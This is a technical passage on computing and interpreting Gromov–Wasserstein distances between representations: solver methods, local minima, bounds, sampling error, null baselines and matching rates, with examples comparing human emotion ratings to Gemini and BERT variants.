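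Where GW and PW both apply, Peyré shows that $GW\le 2\,PW\le 2W$, and that for points in the same Euclidean space, GW is zero exactly when PW is. The two distances can differ when the agents are not identical. For A and C, the squared PW distance is about 0.47 and the squared GW distance is 4/9, or about 0.44. All six matchings tie here too, because C has the same symmetries under either distance.

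## Computing the distance and estimating it from samples

Listing every matching, as in the triangle examples, is impractical beyond a dozen or so items. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, used GW to compare people's visual judgements of 72 images with their verbal descriptions of the same images. Seventy-two items have about 6 × 10¹⁰³ one-to-one matchings. Programs therefore search for a good coupling, and the GW value they return equals the true distance only if that coupling is the best one.

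### Why the search is harder than for Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein cost and the constraints on the row and column sums are all linear in the coupling. Minimising the cost is therefore a linear programme, so a coupling that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.

Linear programmes also provide proofs of optimality. For agents A and B, one such proof assigns 27, 0 and 43 to a, b and c, and 49, 58 and 9 to a′, b′ and c′. For every pair of items, one from each agent, the two numbers add up to at most the squared distance between the items. For a and a′, for instance, the sum is 76 and the squared distance is 100. The average squared distance under any coupling is therefore at least the average of the first three numbers plus the average of the last three, which is 70/3 + 116/3 = 62. The matching that achieves 62 must be optimal, so there is no need to check the others.

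The GW sum is quadratic in the coupling, which appears twice, as $\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discrete Gromov–Wasserstein Duality* that the problem is generally not convex, so the standard method for such proofs does not apply. Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Relation-Aware Slicing in Cross-Domain Alignment*, describe it as a quadratic assignment problem, a class that is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every problem in this class in time polynomial in the number of items.

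Agents A and B are the same triangle, so the GW distance between them is 0. Even so, all six matchings are local minima, because moving a little weight away from any of them, in any direction, raises the GW sum. A search that takes only small downhill steps can therefore end at the worst matching, where the GW sum is 16/9 instead of 0.

### Conditional gradient

Conditional gradient, also called the Frank–Wolfe method, replaces the quadratic problem with a series of linear ones.

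1. Start from some coupling $\Gamma$, usually the even spread $\Gamma_{ik}=p_iq_k$.
2. Holding $\Gamma$ fixed, compute a cost for every possible match,
$$C_{ik}=2\sum_{j,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{jl}.$$
This is the rate at which the GW sum grows as weight is added to the match of $i$ with $k$.
3. Solve the ordinary transport problem with cost $C$. Call the solution $\Gamma^*$.
4. Among the mixtures $(1-t)\Gamma+t\,\Gamma^*$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, choose the one with the lowest GW sum. This is the line search. The sum is quadratic in $t$, so a formula gives the answer.
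5. Return to step 2 with the new coupling, and stop when the GW sum no longer falls.

The sum never rises, but the method can stop at a poor coupling. Start it at the worst matching of A with B, which pairs a with c′, b with b′ and c with a′. In units of 2/3, the costs in step 2 are these:

| | a′ | b′ | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 32 | 35 | **4** |
| b | 35 | **8** | 35 |
| c | **4** | 35 | 32 |

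The starting matching minimizes the linear approximation, so the search ends immediately. Pairing a with a′ adds a large term to the approximation because the old coupling still pairs a with c′. The term therefore compares a's zero distance from itself with the distance of 4 between a′ and c′. The right matching has a GW objective of 0, but a linear approximation made at the wrong matching does not reveal this.

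The even spread is a better start. When all items have equal weight, the first-round cost of matching an item in A with an item in B depends only on each item's distances within its own set, and the solution pairs items in order of their average distance. In both A and B these averages are 7/3, 8/3 and 3, counting each item's zero distance to itself. Because they are all different, the first round finds the right matching.

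It can fail when items have the same average distance. In the earlier example with four photos, cat and car have the same average distance, and so do dog and truck. When we compare the original network with its rotated version, four matchings therefore tie in the first round. Two of them have a GW cost of 0. The other two exchange only one of the pairs, for example cat with car, and have a cost of 8. These two are local minima, so if the transport solver returns one of them, the program stops there and gives a GW value of √8, about 2.8, for two networks with the same relational structure.

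Most of the computing time goes into step 2. For $n$ items in each agent, it involves $n^2$ possible matches and a sum of $n^2$ terms for each, so $n^4$ terms in total. That is 27 million for 72 images and a trillion for 1,000. Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon (2016), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Averaging of Kernel and Distance Matrices*, showed how to avoid this by expanding the square:

$$\sum_{j,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{jl}=\sum_jD_{ij}^2\,p_j+\sum_l D_{kl}'^{\,2}\,q_l-2\,(D\,\Gamma\,D')_{ik}.$$

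The first two terms stay the same throughout the search. The third takes two matrix multiplications, each with about $n^3$ steps, so 1,000 items need about two billion multiplications instead of a trillion. Absolute differences don't split up in this way, which is one practical reason the squared version is popular. Solving the transport problem in step 3 exactly also takes roughly $n^3$ steps.

If the dissimilarities are squared Euclidean distances between points with $d$ coordinates, the number of operations falls further, to about $n^2d$. Squared distances can be computed from inner products, so a program can store the table of distances as a product of two narrow tables, each with $d+2$ columns.

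### Entropic GW

The second standard solver, which Sarkar and colleagues credit to Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon and to a parallel paper by Solomon and others, adds a penalty to the GW sum:

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i,k}\Gamma_{ik}\log\frac{\Gamma_{ik}}{p_iq_k}.$$

The penalty is zero when the coupling is spread evenly and grows as the coupling concentrates on fewer matches. The analyst chooses the penalty's strength $\varepsilon$. Each round has three steps.

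1. Compute the costs $C_{ik}$ from the current coupling, as before.
2. Form the table $p_iq_k\,e^{-C_{ik}/\varepsilon}$, which has large entries where matches are cheap.
3. Rescale the rows so that they sum to $p_i$, then the columns so that they sum to $q_k$, then the rows again, and continue until both conditions hold. This is Sinkhorn's algorithm, and the result is the next coupling.

Each rescaling takes only about $n^2$ operations, and simple multiplications like these run fast on graphics processors.

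A small example shows what $\varepsilon$ does. Suppose each agent places two equally weighted items at distance 1. Each coupling then corresponds to a number $m$ between −1 and 1. The coupling puts weight $(1+m)/4$ on each of the pairs first-with-first and second-with-second, and $(1-m)/4$ on each of the other two pairs. The values $m=1$ and $m=-1$ give the two one-to-one matchings, and $m=0$ spreads the weight evenly. The GW sum is $(1-m^2)/2$, which is 0 for both matchings, and one full round of the algorithm changes $m$ to $\tanh(m/\varepsilon)$.

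With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a start at $m=0.1$, successive rounds give 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and the values settle at 0.96. A start at −0.1 leads to −0.96. A start at exactly 0 stays there for ever, although 0 is the worst coupling of all. For other values of $\varepsilon$, a start at a positive $m$ ends as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | final $m$ | GW sum without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
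| 1 or more | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

When $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, every start leads to the same answer, but that answer contains no information about which items correspond. Below 1 there are two minima again, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on the start.

Rioux and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this. When the penalty exceeds a threshold that depends on the two dissimilarity matrices, the search becomes convex, so it has no bad local minima. But the threshold can be very large. For 100 points on a unit sphere and a rotated copy of them, it was about 2,815, while the squared difference between two distances on the sphere is at most π², or about 10. A penalty that strong keeps every entry of the optimal coupling within about 3% of the even spread, so the guarantee of a unique answer is of little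 use to someone who wants a matching.

When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the problem has more local minima, Sinkhorn's algorithm needs more iterations, and $e^{-C_{ik}/\varepsilon}$ can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

### Many starts and a search over the penalty

Since no single run is reliable, practitioners usually run the solver many times from different random couplings, over a range of values of $\varepsilon$, and keep the coupling with the lowest GW sum. Random couplings with positive weight on every pair are better starting points than random one-to-one matchings. In the triangle example, the solver gets stuck at every one-to-one matching.

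The comparison between runs has to leave out the penalty, because runs at different $\varepsilon$ minimise different quantities and a lower total might only reflect a weaker penalty. Conditional gradient can also start from the best entropic coupling and remove its remaining blur.

Choosing the run with the lowest GW sum does not use the known correspondence. If an analyst instead chose the run with the highest matching rate, they would be using the true labels to select the coupling, and the matching rate would no longer be evidence that the correspondence can be recovered from structure alone.

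There is no general rule for how many starts are enough. It is encouraging if the lowest value keeps recurring, but the search could still have missed a lower minimum that few starting points lead to. The next-best solutions are also worth keeping to check for near-ties, which make the matching unreliable.

### Bounding the distance from both sides

The best coupling has the smallest GW sum, so the root of any coupling's GW sum is an upper bound on the distance, even if the search found a poor coupling. A lower bound must hold for all couplings, and it can come from a summary of each agent that doesn't involve matching.

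One such summary is the distribution of distances between two items drawn at random from an agent, according to their weights and allowing the same item twice. Any coupling of the items also pairs draws from one agent with draws from the other, which gives one way of moving the first agent's distribution of distances onto the second's. The coupling's GW cost is the cost of this move, so it can't be lower than the minimum cost over all ways of moving one distribution onto the other. Since distances are single numbers, sorting both lists and pairing them in order achieves this minimum.

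For agents A and C, a third of the draws give 0 in both. The rest give 3, 4 and 5 equally often in A, and always give 4 in C. The lower bound on the squared distance is therefore 2/9 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 4/9. The matchings attain this bound, so the GW distance is 2/3, and there is no need to check the other couplings. The lower bound from the previous section, the difference in spread, gives only 0.07.

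The two bounds are not always equal. The trapezium and the kite have identical lists of distances, so the lower bound is 0, while the best matching gives 0.87. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov--Wasserstein Learning* extends the lower bound from pairs to groups of $r$ items. One draws $r$ items at a time, records all the distances among them in a small table, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions of tables. With $r=3$, each table gives the side lengths of a triangle. The trapezium contains two triangles with sides √2, 2 and √10, but the kite contains none, so the bound is above 0. As $r$ grows, the bound never decreases, and it converges to the GW distance.

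The paper also bounds the remaining gap, but the bound is loose. If two agents have 72 items each, no distance is above 1, and differences are absolute instead of squared, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require $r$ = 28,800. The experiments use $r$ no higher than 12, because a table for $r$ items has $r(r-1)/2$ entries and its distribution becomes hard to estimate as $r$ grows.

For large problems, the method samples a fixed number of tables, projects them onto random lines and sorts the results. Once distances are available, its running time doesn't depend on the number of items, and it handled graphs of 1,000 nodes. The comparison included exact GW only for graphs of up to 120 nodes. In four classification tasks on small molecules, the method was about as accurate as entropic GW in two and more accurate in the other two, by 4 and 8 percentage points, but accuracy varied by about as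 much between test splits.

The method returns no coupling, so it can't show which items correspond. It also guarantees a lower bound on the GW distance only when it is calculated exactly. An estimate from sampled tables can exceed the GW distance, because two finite samples differ even when they come from the same distribution.

### How the number of samples and the dimension matter

A GW distance computed from 72 images measures how differently two agents arrange those images. If we want the distance for all images of that kind, the choice of sample adds another error, which no solver can remove.

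Leung, Okada and Wong (2026), in *Sample Complexity for the 2-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, determined how fast this error shrinks. Suppose each agent's representations lie in a bounded region of Euclidean space, and $n$ items are drawn independently for each agent. Let $d$ be the smaller of the two dimensions. The expected error in the squared GW distance is then at most a constant times

$$n^{-2/\max(4,\,d)},$$

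with an additional factor of $\log n$ when $d=4$. Apart from this logarithm, the rate is the best possible: for some pairs of distributions the error shrinks no faster. The cost of halving the bound rises steeply with dimension:

| Smaller dimension | Increase in samples needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 times |
| 10 | 32 times |
| 20 | 1,024 times |
| 50 | about 34 million times |

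The smaller dimension sets the rate. If one agent represents places by two coordinates and the other by 768, the error shrinks at the same rate as for two agents with two coordinates each, though the constant can be larger. The earlier general bound had the larger dimension in the exponent, giving $n^{-1/768}$ in this case, which barely shrinks as $n$ grows.

An equally sharp result already existed for the variant that compares squared distances, where the algebra is simpler. Leung and colleagues extended it to ordinary distances by choosing half-spaces at random and recording which of them contain each point. The distance between two points is proportional to how often a half-space separates them, so an ordinary distance becomes a squared distance between two long lists of zeros and ones. This turns the GW problem into a family of ordinary transport problems, whose sampling errors are well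 understood.

These rates describe the worst case. Network activations with 768 coordinates often vary mainly along far fewer directions. Rioux and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for squared distances, the rate depends on this lower intrinsic dimension. They also prove that when the number of possible items is finite, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, with a constant that grows with that number.

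The theorem of Leung and colleagues does not fully apply to typical experiments. It concerns the exact minimum, but a solver may add error. It also assumes that the two agents' samples are independent, but experimenters usually show both agents the same stimuli.

Sampling also makes identical agents look different. Two random samples of images from the same network will almost always have a positive GW distance, and in high dimensions that distance can remain large for any realistic sample size. A raw value therefore needs a baseline, which the next section discusses.

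### Sliced distances

Another way to save time is to project the points onto a line, where problems are often easy. This works for inner-product GW. If the two agents' items lie at positions $x_i$ and $y_k$ on a line, the sum becomes

$$\Big(\sum_i p_ix_i^2\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_k q_ky_k^2\Big)^2-2\Big(\sum_{i,k}x_iy_k\Gamma_{ik}\Big)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the coupling, and it lowers the distance most when the sum inside the bracket is as far from zero as possible. That sum is highest when the items are paired in the same order and lowest when they are paired in opposite orders, so it's enough to sort both lists and try those two pairings. Gong, Rioux and Goldfeld (2026) prove this for arbitrary distributions on a line in *Sliced Inner Product Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*. For agents with more dimensions, they average the squared distance over many random lines and look for the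 rotation of one agent that minimizes the average.

The sampling error of this sliced distance shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for bounded data in any number of dimensions. For finite sets of points in the same space, the average over all lines is zero exactly when the full inner-product distance is zero. When Gong and colleagues compared a BERT language model with 23 smaller models trained to imitate it, the sliced distance followed the same trends as centred kernel alignment.

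However, there are still local minima, now in the search over rotations, where the algorithm guarantees only a critical point, meaning a rotation that satisfies the usual condition for a minimum. The method also needs vectors instead of a table of ratings, and it still depends on the origin. Each line has its own pairing of the items, so there is no single coupling to inspect.

Ordinary GW has no such convenient solution on a line. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) proposed the same sorting rule for squared distances, but Gong and colleagues report that a later counterexample refuted it. Sorting still gives a valid coupling on each line, so it gives an upper bound on the GW distance there, but not always the minimum.

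This matters for methods that build on the 2019 work, including that of Sarkar and colleagues. A random line in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most differences between items, so many random lines are uninformative. To use fewer of these, Sarkar and colleagues take the difference between two items in each agent and favour lines halfway between the two differences. But "halfway" is defined only if the agents share coordinates, and researchers usually use GW because the agents don't.

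### Duality and a test for isomorphism

Rioux and colleagues recover part of what GW lacks compared with linear programmes. Write the coupling as one long list of numbers, $x$. The part of the GW sum that depends on the coupling is the difference of two convex terms, $\tfrac12\|B_1x\|^2-\tfrac12\|B_0x\|^2$, where the matrices $B_1$ and $B_0$ come from the two dissimilarity matrices. Each term can be rewritten using

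$$\tfrac12\|Bx\|^2=\max_v\left\{v\cdot Bx-\tfrac12\|v\|^2\right\},$$

which is linear in $x$ for any fixed $v$. What remains is an ordinary transport problem whose cost depends on two auxiliary lists, $u$ and $v$. The best $v$ is easy to find because that part of the problem is concave. All the difficulty is now in the search for $u$.

This holds for any two finite agents and any dissimilarities, whereas earlier results of this kind required special dissimilarities. With an entropic penalty, it also gives an algorithm that converges at a guaranteed rate, but only to an approximately stationary point. Proving that a particular $u$ is the best still requires ruling out all the others, so there is no certificate like the one for the Wasserstein cost of 62.

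In tests with up to 16,384 items and matrices of simple structure, the basic version of the algorithm took about as long as the standard entropic solver and produced practically identical final couplings. However, the non-convex tests used a penalty of 1, with all similarities scaled to at most 1. A sharp matching needs smaller penalties, and these tests give little evidence that the two methods would also agree there.

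The duality also yields a statistical test of whether two finite metric measure spaces are isomorphic, that is, whether their GW distance is zero. The test assumes that the dissimilarities among the possible items are known, but that the weights have to be estimated from $n$ random draws per agent. It multiplies the squared GW distance between the samples by $\sqrt n$ and rejects isomorphism if the result exceeds a critical value. Rioux and colleagues find this value by simulating random noise and solving a linear programme for each simulated draw, because the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data, can fail here.

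With enough samples, the test wrongly rejects isomorphic pairs no more often than the chosen error rate. The probability that it detects any real difference approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If a space has symmetries, the critical value may be higher than necessary, which makes small differences harder to detect.

They tried the test on random sources of five-node graphs, with whole graphs as the items. Two of the sources differed only in how the nodes were numbered. A third had the same probability for each edge, but one edge was independent of the others, whereas in the first two it depended on another edge. As the samples grew from 10 to 5,000 graphs, the rate at which the test missed this difference fell towards zero. An earlier test that in effect compared the edges one at a time kept missing it.

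The guarantee assumes that the program finds the true minimum. A local minimum makes the test statistic too large and can make the test reject a pair that is isomorphic. The hypothesis is also very strict for learned representations, because two networks whose distances differ even slightly are not isomorphic, and the test will detect the difference if the sample is large enough.

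## Turning a distance into a test of shared structure

The isomorphism test at the end of the last section can show that two agents differ. Researchers more often want to show that they have learned something in common, but a small GW value alone is poor evidence for that.

### Unrelated agents can have a small GW value

Suppose two agents represent the same 100 items by vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Every vector points in a random direction, independently of all the others, so an item's neighbours in one agent give no information about its neighbours in the other. The squared distance between two such vectors is

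$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2-2\,x\cdot y .$$

The inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. Nearly every distance is therefore close to $\sqrt2\approx 1.414$, with a standard deviation of about 0.022, an effect called distance concentration.

Any one-to-one matching of the items compares distances near 1.414 with each other. Their average squared difference is twice the variance of the distances, or about 1/1000. The squared GW distance is therefore at most about 1/1000, and the GW distance at most about 0.03, even though the agents have nothing in common in how they group the items. A solver will lower the value further by picking the matching with the most accidental agreement.

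In $d$ dimensions the same calculation gives a GW distance of at most about $1/\sqrt d$. This bound is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000, so wider layers can make agents look more alike without any change in what they share.

In the four-photo example from the first section, the original network and the one with a doubled unit produce identical outputs, and both keep animals apart from vehicles. Their GW distance is 0.074 after we divide each table of distances by its spread. For the unrelated agents' random vectors, the same normalisation gives at most 0.022. Judged by GW alone, the unrelated agents would seem more similar than the two networks that compute the same function, whose distance is more than three times as large.

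### The test as a procedure

A GW value needs other GW values beside it, all obtained in the same way. A full test goes like this:

1. Choose the items, the layer and the dissimilarity before computing any GW value.
2. Normalise the scale of both dissimilarity matrices.
3. Run the solver with a fixed number of starts, and keep the coupling with the lowest GW sum.
4. Do the same for pairs of agents that ought to agree as well as agents of this kind can. This gives a ceiling on agreement.
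5. Do the same for untrained agents and for data whose structure a shuffle has destroyed. These give floors.
6. Only now bring in the known correspondence, and use it to score the coupling.

The first step matters because three dissimilarities, three normalisations and twelve layers give 108 GW values, and the lowest will look impressive even if the agents are unrelated.

### What each normalisation erases

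Dividing each matrix by its largest entry removes differences in overall scale and keeps the ratios between distances. However, the largest entry may come from a single odd item, which then determines the scale of all the other distances. Dividing by the mean also removes differences in scale and is more stable, because one odd item among 100 appears in only 2% of the pairs.

Histogram matching goes further by giving both agents the same set of dissimilarity values. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) sort each agent's dissimilarities and replace each value in the second agent with the value of the same rank in the first. The two agents can then differ only in which pairs are near and which are far.

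Histogram matching is useful when one agent uses its rating scale more cautiously than another, but it also erases real differences. For example, agent A, the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, has a squared GW distance of 0.36 from a nearly equilateral triangle with sides 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Histogram matching turns the second triangle into a copy of the first, so the distance drops to 0. If the differences of 0.1 were measurement noise, the procedure has enlarged that noise tenfold, and the apparent agreement comes from the noise.

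None of these methods fixes distance concentration. Division shrinks the typical distance (1.414) and its spread (0.022) by the same factor, and the distance histograms of two sets of random vectors already nearly coincide.

### Ceilings

Asanuma and colleagues compared people's emotional responses to 550 short video clips with the responses predicted by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can process video. Four people rated each of 80 emotions, with different people rating different emotions. To measure how well people agree with each other, they split each emotion's four raters into two pairs and averaged the ratings within each pair, which gave two artificial "participants". GW correctly matched 90 of the 550 clips (16.4%) between these two. That rate, rather than 100%, is the benchmark for the comparison between people and Gemini, where GW correctly matched 13 clips (2.4%).

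This ceiling is approximate. Each half averages two raters per emotion, so it is noisier than the average of all four, which lowers the agreement between halves. On a simpler measure, the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same clip, Gemini agreed with people slightly better (0.374 on average) than the two halves agreed with each other (0.313). Agreement between the halves is also biased upward, because some people rated two emotions and could contribute to both halves, though never for the same emotion.

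For neural networks, a natural way to estimate the ceiling on similarity is to train the same design several times with different random seeds. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) count a difference between two representations as detectable only if it exceeds the difference between networks that differ only in their seed. If the GW value between two different designs is no larger than the typical value between seeds, it is as low as one can reasonably expect.

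### Floors

An untrained network with random weights tends to give similar activations to similar inputs, so two untrained networks can represent the same photos as similar just because the photos have similar pixels. If the GW value between trained agents is no lower than between untrained ones, the stimuli and the architecture are enough to explain the result. But training can change how concentrated each agent's distances are. If untrained agents' distances are all nearly equal, the GW value between them will be very low, as it was for the random vectors, and trained agents with a real common structure may not have a lower one.

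Shuffled data avoid this problem if the shuffle preserves the distribution of distances, at least roughly. Different shuffles preserve different things, and the conclusion depends on which one the analyst used:

| Shuffle | What survives | What a GW value below this floor supports |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of one dissimilarity matrix | The list of distances | The agents share more than a list of distances |
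| Each unit's activations, across all items | Each unit's range of values | The agents share structure that depends on combinations of units |
| Each unit's activations, within each category | The category centres as well | The agents share some arrangement within categories |

The first of these floors is easy to beat. Distances between real points constrain one another, since two items that are both close to a third can't be far apart. A shuffled table need not satisfy such constraints, so two agents might beat this floor merely because both place their items in a space of few dimensions.

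If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles give a GW value at least as low as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 10 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. Asanuma and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles for their correlations but only 10 for GW, because each GW comparison takes a lot of computation, so their ranges for chance agreement under GW are rough.

The solver has to search as thoroughly in one comparison as in another. Asanuma and colleagues used 10,000 random starts for sets of up to about 500 clips, 1,000 for sets of about 750, and 200 for sets of about 2,000. Using fewer starts may partly explain the poorer matching in their larger sets.

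### Why relabelling the items does not work as a null

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two agents' dissimilarity matrices entry by entry, with the items matched in advance. Its null distribution is simple to build by repeatedly shuffling one agent's item labels, which moves the rows and columns of its matrix together, and recomputing the correlation each time. If the agents share structure, the true labelling gives a much higher correlation than the shuffled ones.

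For GW this produces nothing. If $P$ is the permutation that relabels the second agent, then

$$GW(D,\;PD'P^{\top}) = GW(D,\,D'),$$

because every coupling of the original items has a counterpart for the relabelled ones with exactly the same cost. A thousand relabellings give the same number a thousand times. If a program reports a spread of values, the spread comes from local minima in its search, and comparing the observed value with it would test the solver instead of the agents. A null for GW has to change the distances themselves.

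Relabelling does work for the matching rate, which depends on the labels.

### Matching rate

Let $c(i)$ be the true counterpart of item $i$. Asanuma and colleagues count item $i$ as matched if $\Gamma_{i,c(i)}$ is the largest entry in row $i$ of the coupling, and the matching rate is the share of matched items. When the coupling is one-to-one, this is the share of correct pairs. When it is blurred, ties can make the rate misleading. If the coupling spreads weight evenly, all entries in a row tie for the largest, so applying the rule literally gives a matching rate of 100% even though the coupling contains no information. Adding up the weight on the true pairs, $\sum_i\Gamma_{i,c(i)}$, avoids this problem and gives $1/n$ for the even spread.

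A random one-to-one matching of $n$ items gets one item right on average, so the theoretical chance level is $1/n$. The number of correct items approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. A random matching therefore gets four or more items right about 2% of the time, whether there are 50 items or 5,000.

The measured chance level can be higher than $1/n$. With 550 clips, $1/n$ is 0.18%, or one clip, but when Asanuma and colleagues shuffled the human ratings and ran GW on the result, the matching rate was between 1.0% and 1.2%, or about six clips. Gemini's 13 matched clips are therefore only about twice the measured chance level, rather than 13 times chance.

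A coupling can also pair a kitten video with a puppy video, which is the wrong item but a similar one. The category matching rate counts a match as correct if both items belong to the same category. If category $c$ contains a share $f_c$ of the items, the chance level is $\sum_c f_c^2$, which is 10% for ten equal categories and higher for ten unequal ones. Asanuma and colleagues had no ready-made categories, so they grouped the clips into ten clusters by their average human ratings. The category matching rate was 66% between the two halves of the human data and 51% between people and Gemini, compared with 17% to 19% for shuffled ratings.

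Together, the two rates indicate how much the agents share beyond categories. If a coupling matched a share $r$ of the items in each category to the right category, but chose at random within it, it would match about $r$ items per category exactly. With ten categories, that predicts about 7 exact matches between the human halves and 5 between people and Gemini, but the actual numbers were 90 and 13. So people clearly agree about individual clips, while most of what Gemini shares with them may be the categories, or somewhat finer groups than these ten.

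### Reading the GW value and the matching rate together

| GW value | Matching rate | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the floors | High for items | The agents share structure and put the same items in the same places |
| Well below the floors | Near chance for items, high for categories | The agents share a coarse arrangement |
| Well below the floors | Near chance for both | The agents have similar structures but place the items differently, or several matchings tie |
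| Not below the floors | High for items | The agents share structure, but their distances differ in scale or spread, or the floor is low because of distance concentration |
| Not below the floors | Near chance for both | There is no evidence of shared structure, or the search failed |

A low GW value with a wrong matching is easy to misread. Evaluating the GW objective at the known correspondence helps to interpret it. If the result is about as low as the GW value, the correct matching is one of several that fit almost equally well, usually because of symmetry, and the solver happened to return another. If it is much higher, the agents place the items differently, as in the example with red and blue swapped.

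The experimenter can use the same number to detect some failed searches. If a solver returns a higher GW value than the known correspondence gives, it has missed a better coupling. The experimenter should still not substitute the known coupling before computing the matching rate, for the same reason that they must not use the true labels to choose between solver runs.

### Cosine or Euclidean distance

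For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both rank pairs of vectors in the same order. The GW values still differ. For the random vectors above, the bound is about 0.03 with Euclidean distance and 0.045 with cosine distance, so a floor computed with one distance can't be used for the other.

When vectors vary in length, cosine and Euclidean distance can even rank neighbors differently. Consider the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first is closer to the second by cosine distance, which is 0 because they point in the same direction, but closer to the third by Euclidean distance, which is about 1.4 compared with 9.

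As noted in the first section, adding the same vector to every item changes only the cosine distances. This can greatly change the GW value. Adding a vector of length 10 to every item in both sets of random vectors shrinks the cosine distances from about 1 to about 0.01 and lowers the GW value about a hundredfold. Subtracting each agent's mean vector before computing cosine distances removes the effect, but the decision to do this should be made in advance. A conclusion that holds under only one reasonable dissimilarity reflects the choice of dissimilarity rather than structure the agents share.

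### A few dominant dimensions

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over dimensions, so the dimensions where the items vary most can outweigh all the others. Suppose two agents both place 60 animals at one end of an axis and 40 vehicles at the other, 10 units away. Each agent also gives every item its own random unit vector in 1,000 further dimensions, independently of the other agent. Items in the same category are then about 1.4 apart, and items in different categories are about 10.1 apart.

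The GW distance is at most about 0.023, compared with a spread of about 7. The category matching rate is 100%, because the two categories differ in size and swapping them would increase the distance. But within each category the matching is random, so on average only 2 of the 100 items are matched to their counterparts. One shared distinction was enough to produce near-perfect agreement by GW. Shuffling activations within categories would reveal this, because the floor would be as low as the observed distance. Another check would be to run GW on the animals alone.

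Ding and colleagues measured how much a few dominant dimensions can hide. They took the last layer of BERT and removed its principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the representations vary along them, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they tracked how accurately a linear classifier could tell from the remainder whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative sentiment. By centred kernel alignment, 97% of the components had to be removed before the layer differed more from the original than the same layer trained from another random seed did. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. For Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after the best rotation, the threshold was about 85% of the components, and accuracy at that point was 70%. The study did not include GW, but GW on Euclidean distances has the same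 bias towards large components.

### The choice of items

The category example also shows that the choice of items can determine the outcome. Agents agree more easily on a set of animals and vehicles than on a set of only dogs.

Selecting items after seeing the results is even riskier, and an analyst who does so has to apply the same selection to the null data. Asanuma and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 100 clips for which Gemini's ratings correlated best with people's, and the matching rate rose from 2.4% to 17%. They point out that some increase was bound to happen, and they applied the same selection to the shuffled ratings. The matching rate for the shuffled ratings was then 4.9% to 5.9%, although $1/n$ for 100 clips is only 1%. Without this step, Gemini's result would have looked 17 times better than chance instead of about three times.

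Repeating the comparison on several random subsets of the items shows how much the result depends on particular items. The subsets should be the same size, because chance levels and the difficulty of the search both change with $n$.

### Formal tests of isomorphism

Statisticians have developed tests with proven error rates, but their null hypothesis is that the two metric measure spaces are isomorphic. Rejecting it shows that the spaces differ, while failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was small.

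Even a proof of isomorphism would also not show that two agents treat the same stimuli alike. These tests assume that each agent's items are an independent random sample from a population, and they compare the shapes of the two populations. The two agents with random unit vectors draw their items from the same uniform distribution over a sphere, so they are isomorphic in this sense. A good test should therefore not reject isomorphism, even though the agents disagree completely about which items are similar.

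Weitkamp, Proksch and colleagues (2020), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distance based Object Matching*, base a test on the distribution of distances, which gives the lower bound on GW from the previous section. Each of an agent's $n$ items takes part in $n-1$ distances, so the distances are not independent and the standard theory for comparing two samples does not apply. Weitkamp and colleagues derive the correct limiting distribution and show that resampling gives critical values, provided the most extreme distances at both ends are trimmed. The test is fast and needs no coupling, but it can't distinguish the trapezium from the kite, or any other pair with equal lists of distances.

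*The DTM-signature for a geometric comparison of metric-measure spaces from samples* (Brécheteau, 2017) uses local information instead. The method averages each item's distances to its nearest neighbours, for example the nearest 5% of the sample. It then compares the two agents' distributions of these averages using Wasserstein distance on a line. Ordinary resampling fails for this statistic too, so Brécheteau calculates the averages from all $N$ items but compares them only on a random subset of $n$.

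In simulations with noisy spirals, with $N$ = 2,000 and $n$ = 20, the test wrongly found a difference between identical spirals about 5% of the time, as intended. It detected a spiral with twice as many turns in 88% of trials, compared with 40% for a standard test on distances between random pairs of points. For a spiral with only one and a half times as many turns, the standard test did better, with a detection rate of 77% compared with 53%, so neither kind of summary is always better.

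The averages can also fail to distinguish spaces that differ. Brécheteau gives an example, due to Mémoli, with nine items in three groups of three. Items are at distance 1 within a group and 2 between groups, and each group has a total weight of 1/3. Regrouping the same nine weights differently, with each group still totalling 1/3, gives a space that is not isomorphic to the first. In both spaces, each item has its own weight at distance 0, a total of 1/3 within distance 1, and the rest at distance 2, so the distributions of averages are identical for every neighbourhood size.

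Two of the conditions are awkward for learned representations. The general guarantee in $d$ dimensions requires $N$ to grow faster than $n^{d/2}$, though faster than $n$ is enough for sufficiently regular data. The test also does not apply to points spread uniformly over a sphere, where every point has the same average distance to its neighbours. Unit-length embeddings that point in all directions come close to this case.

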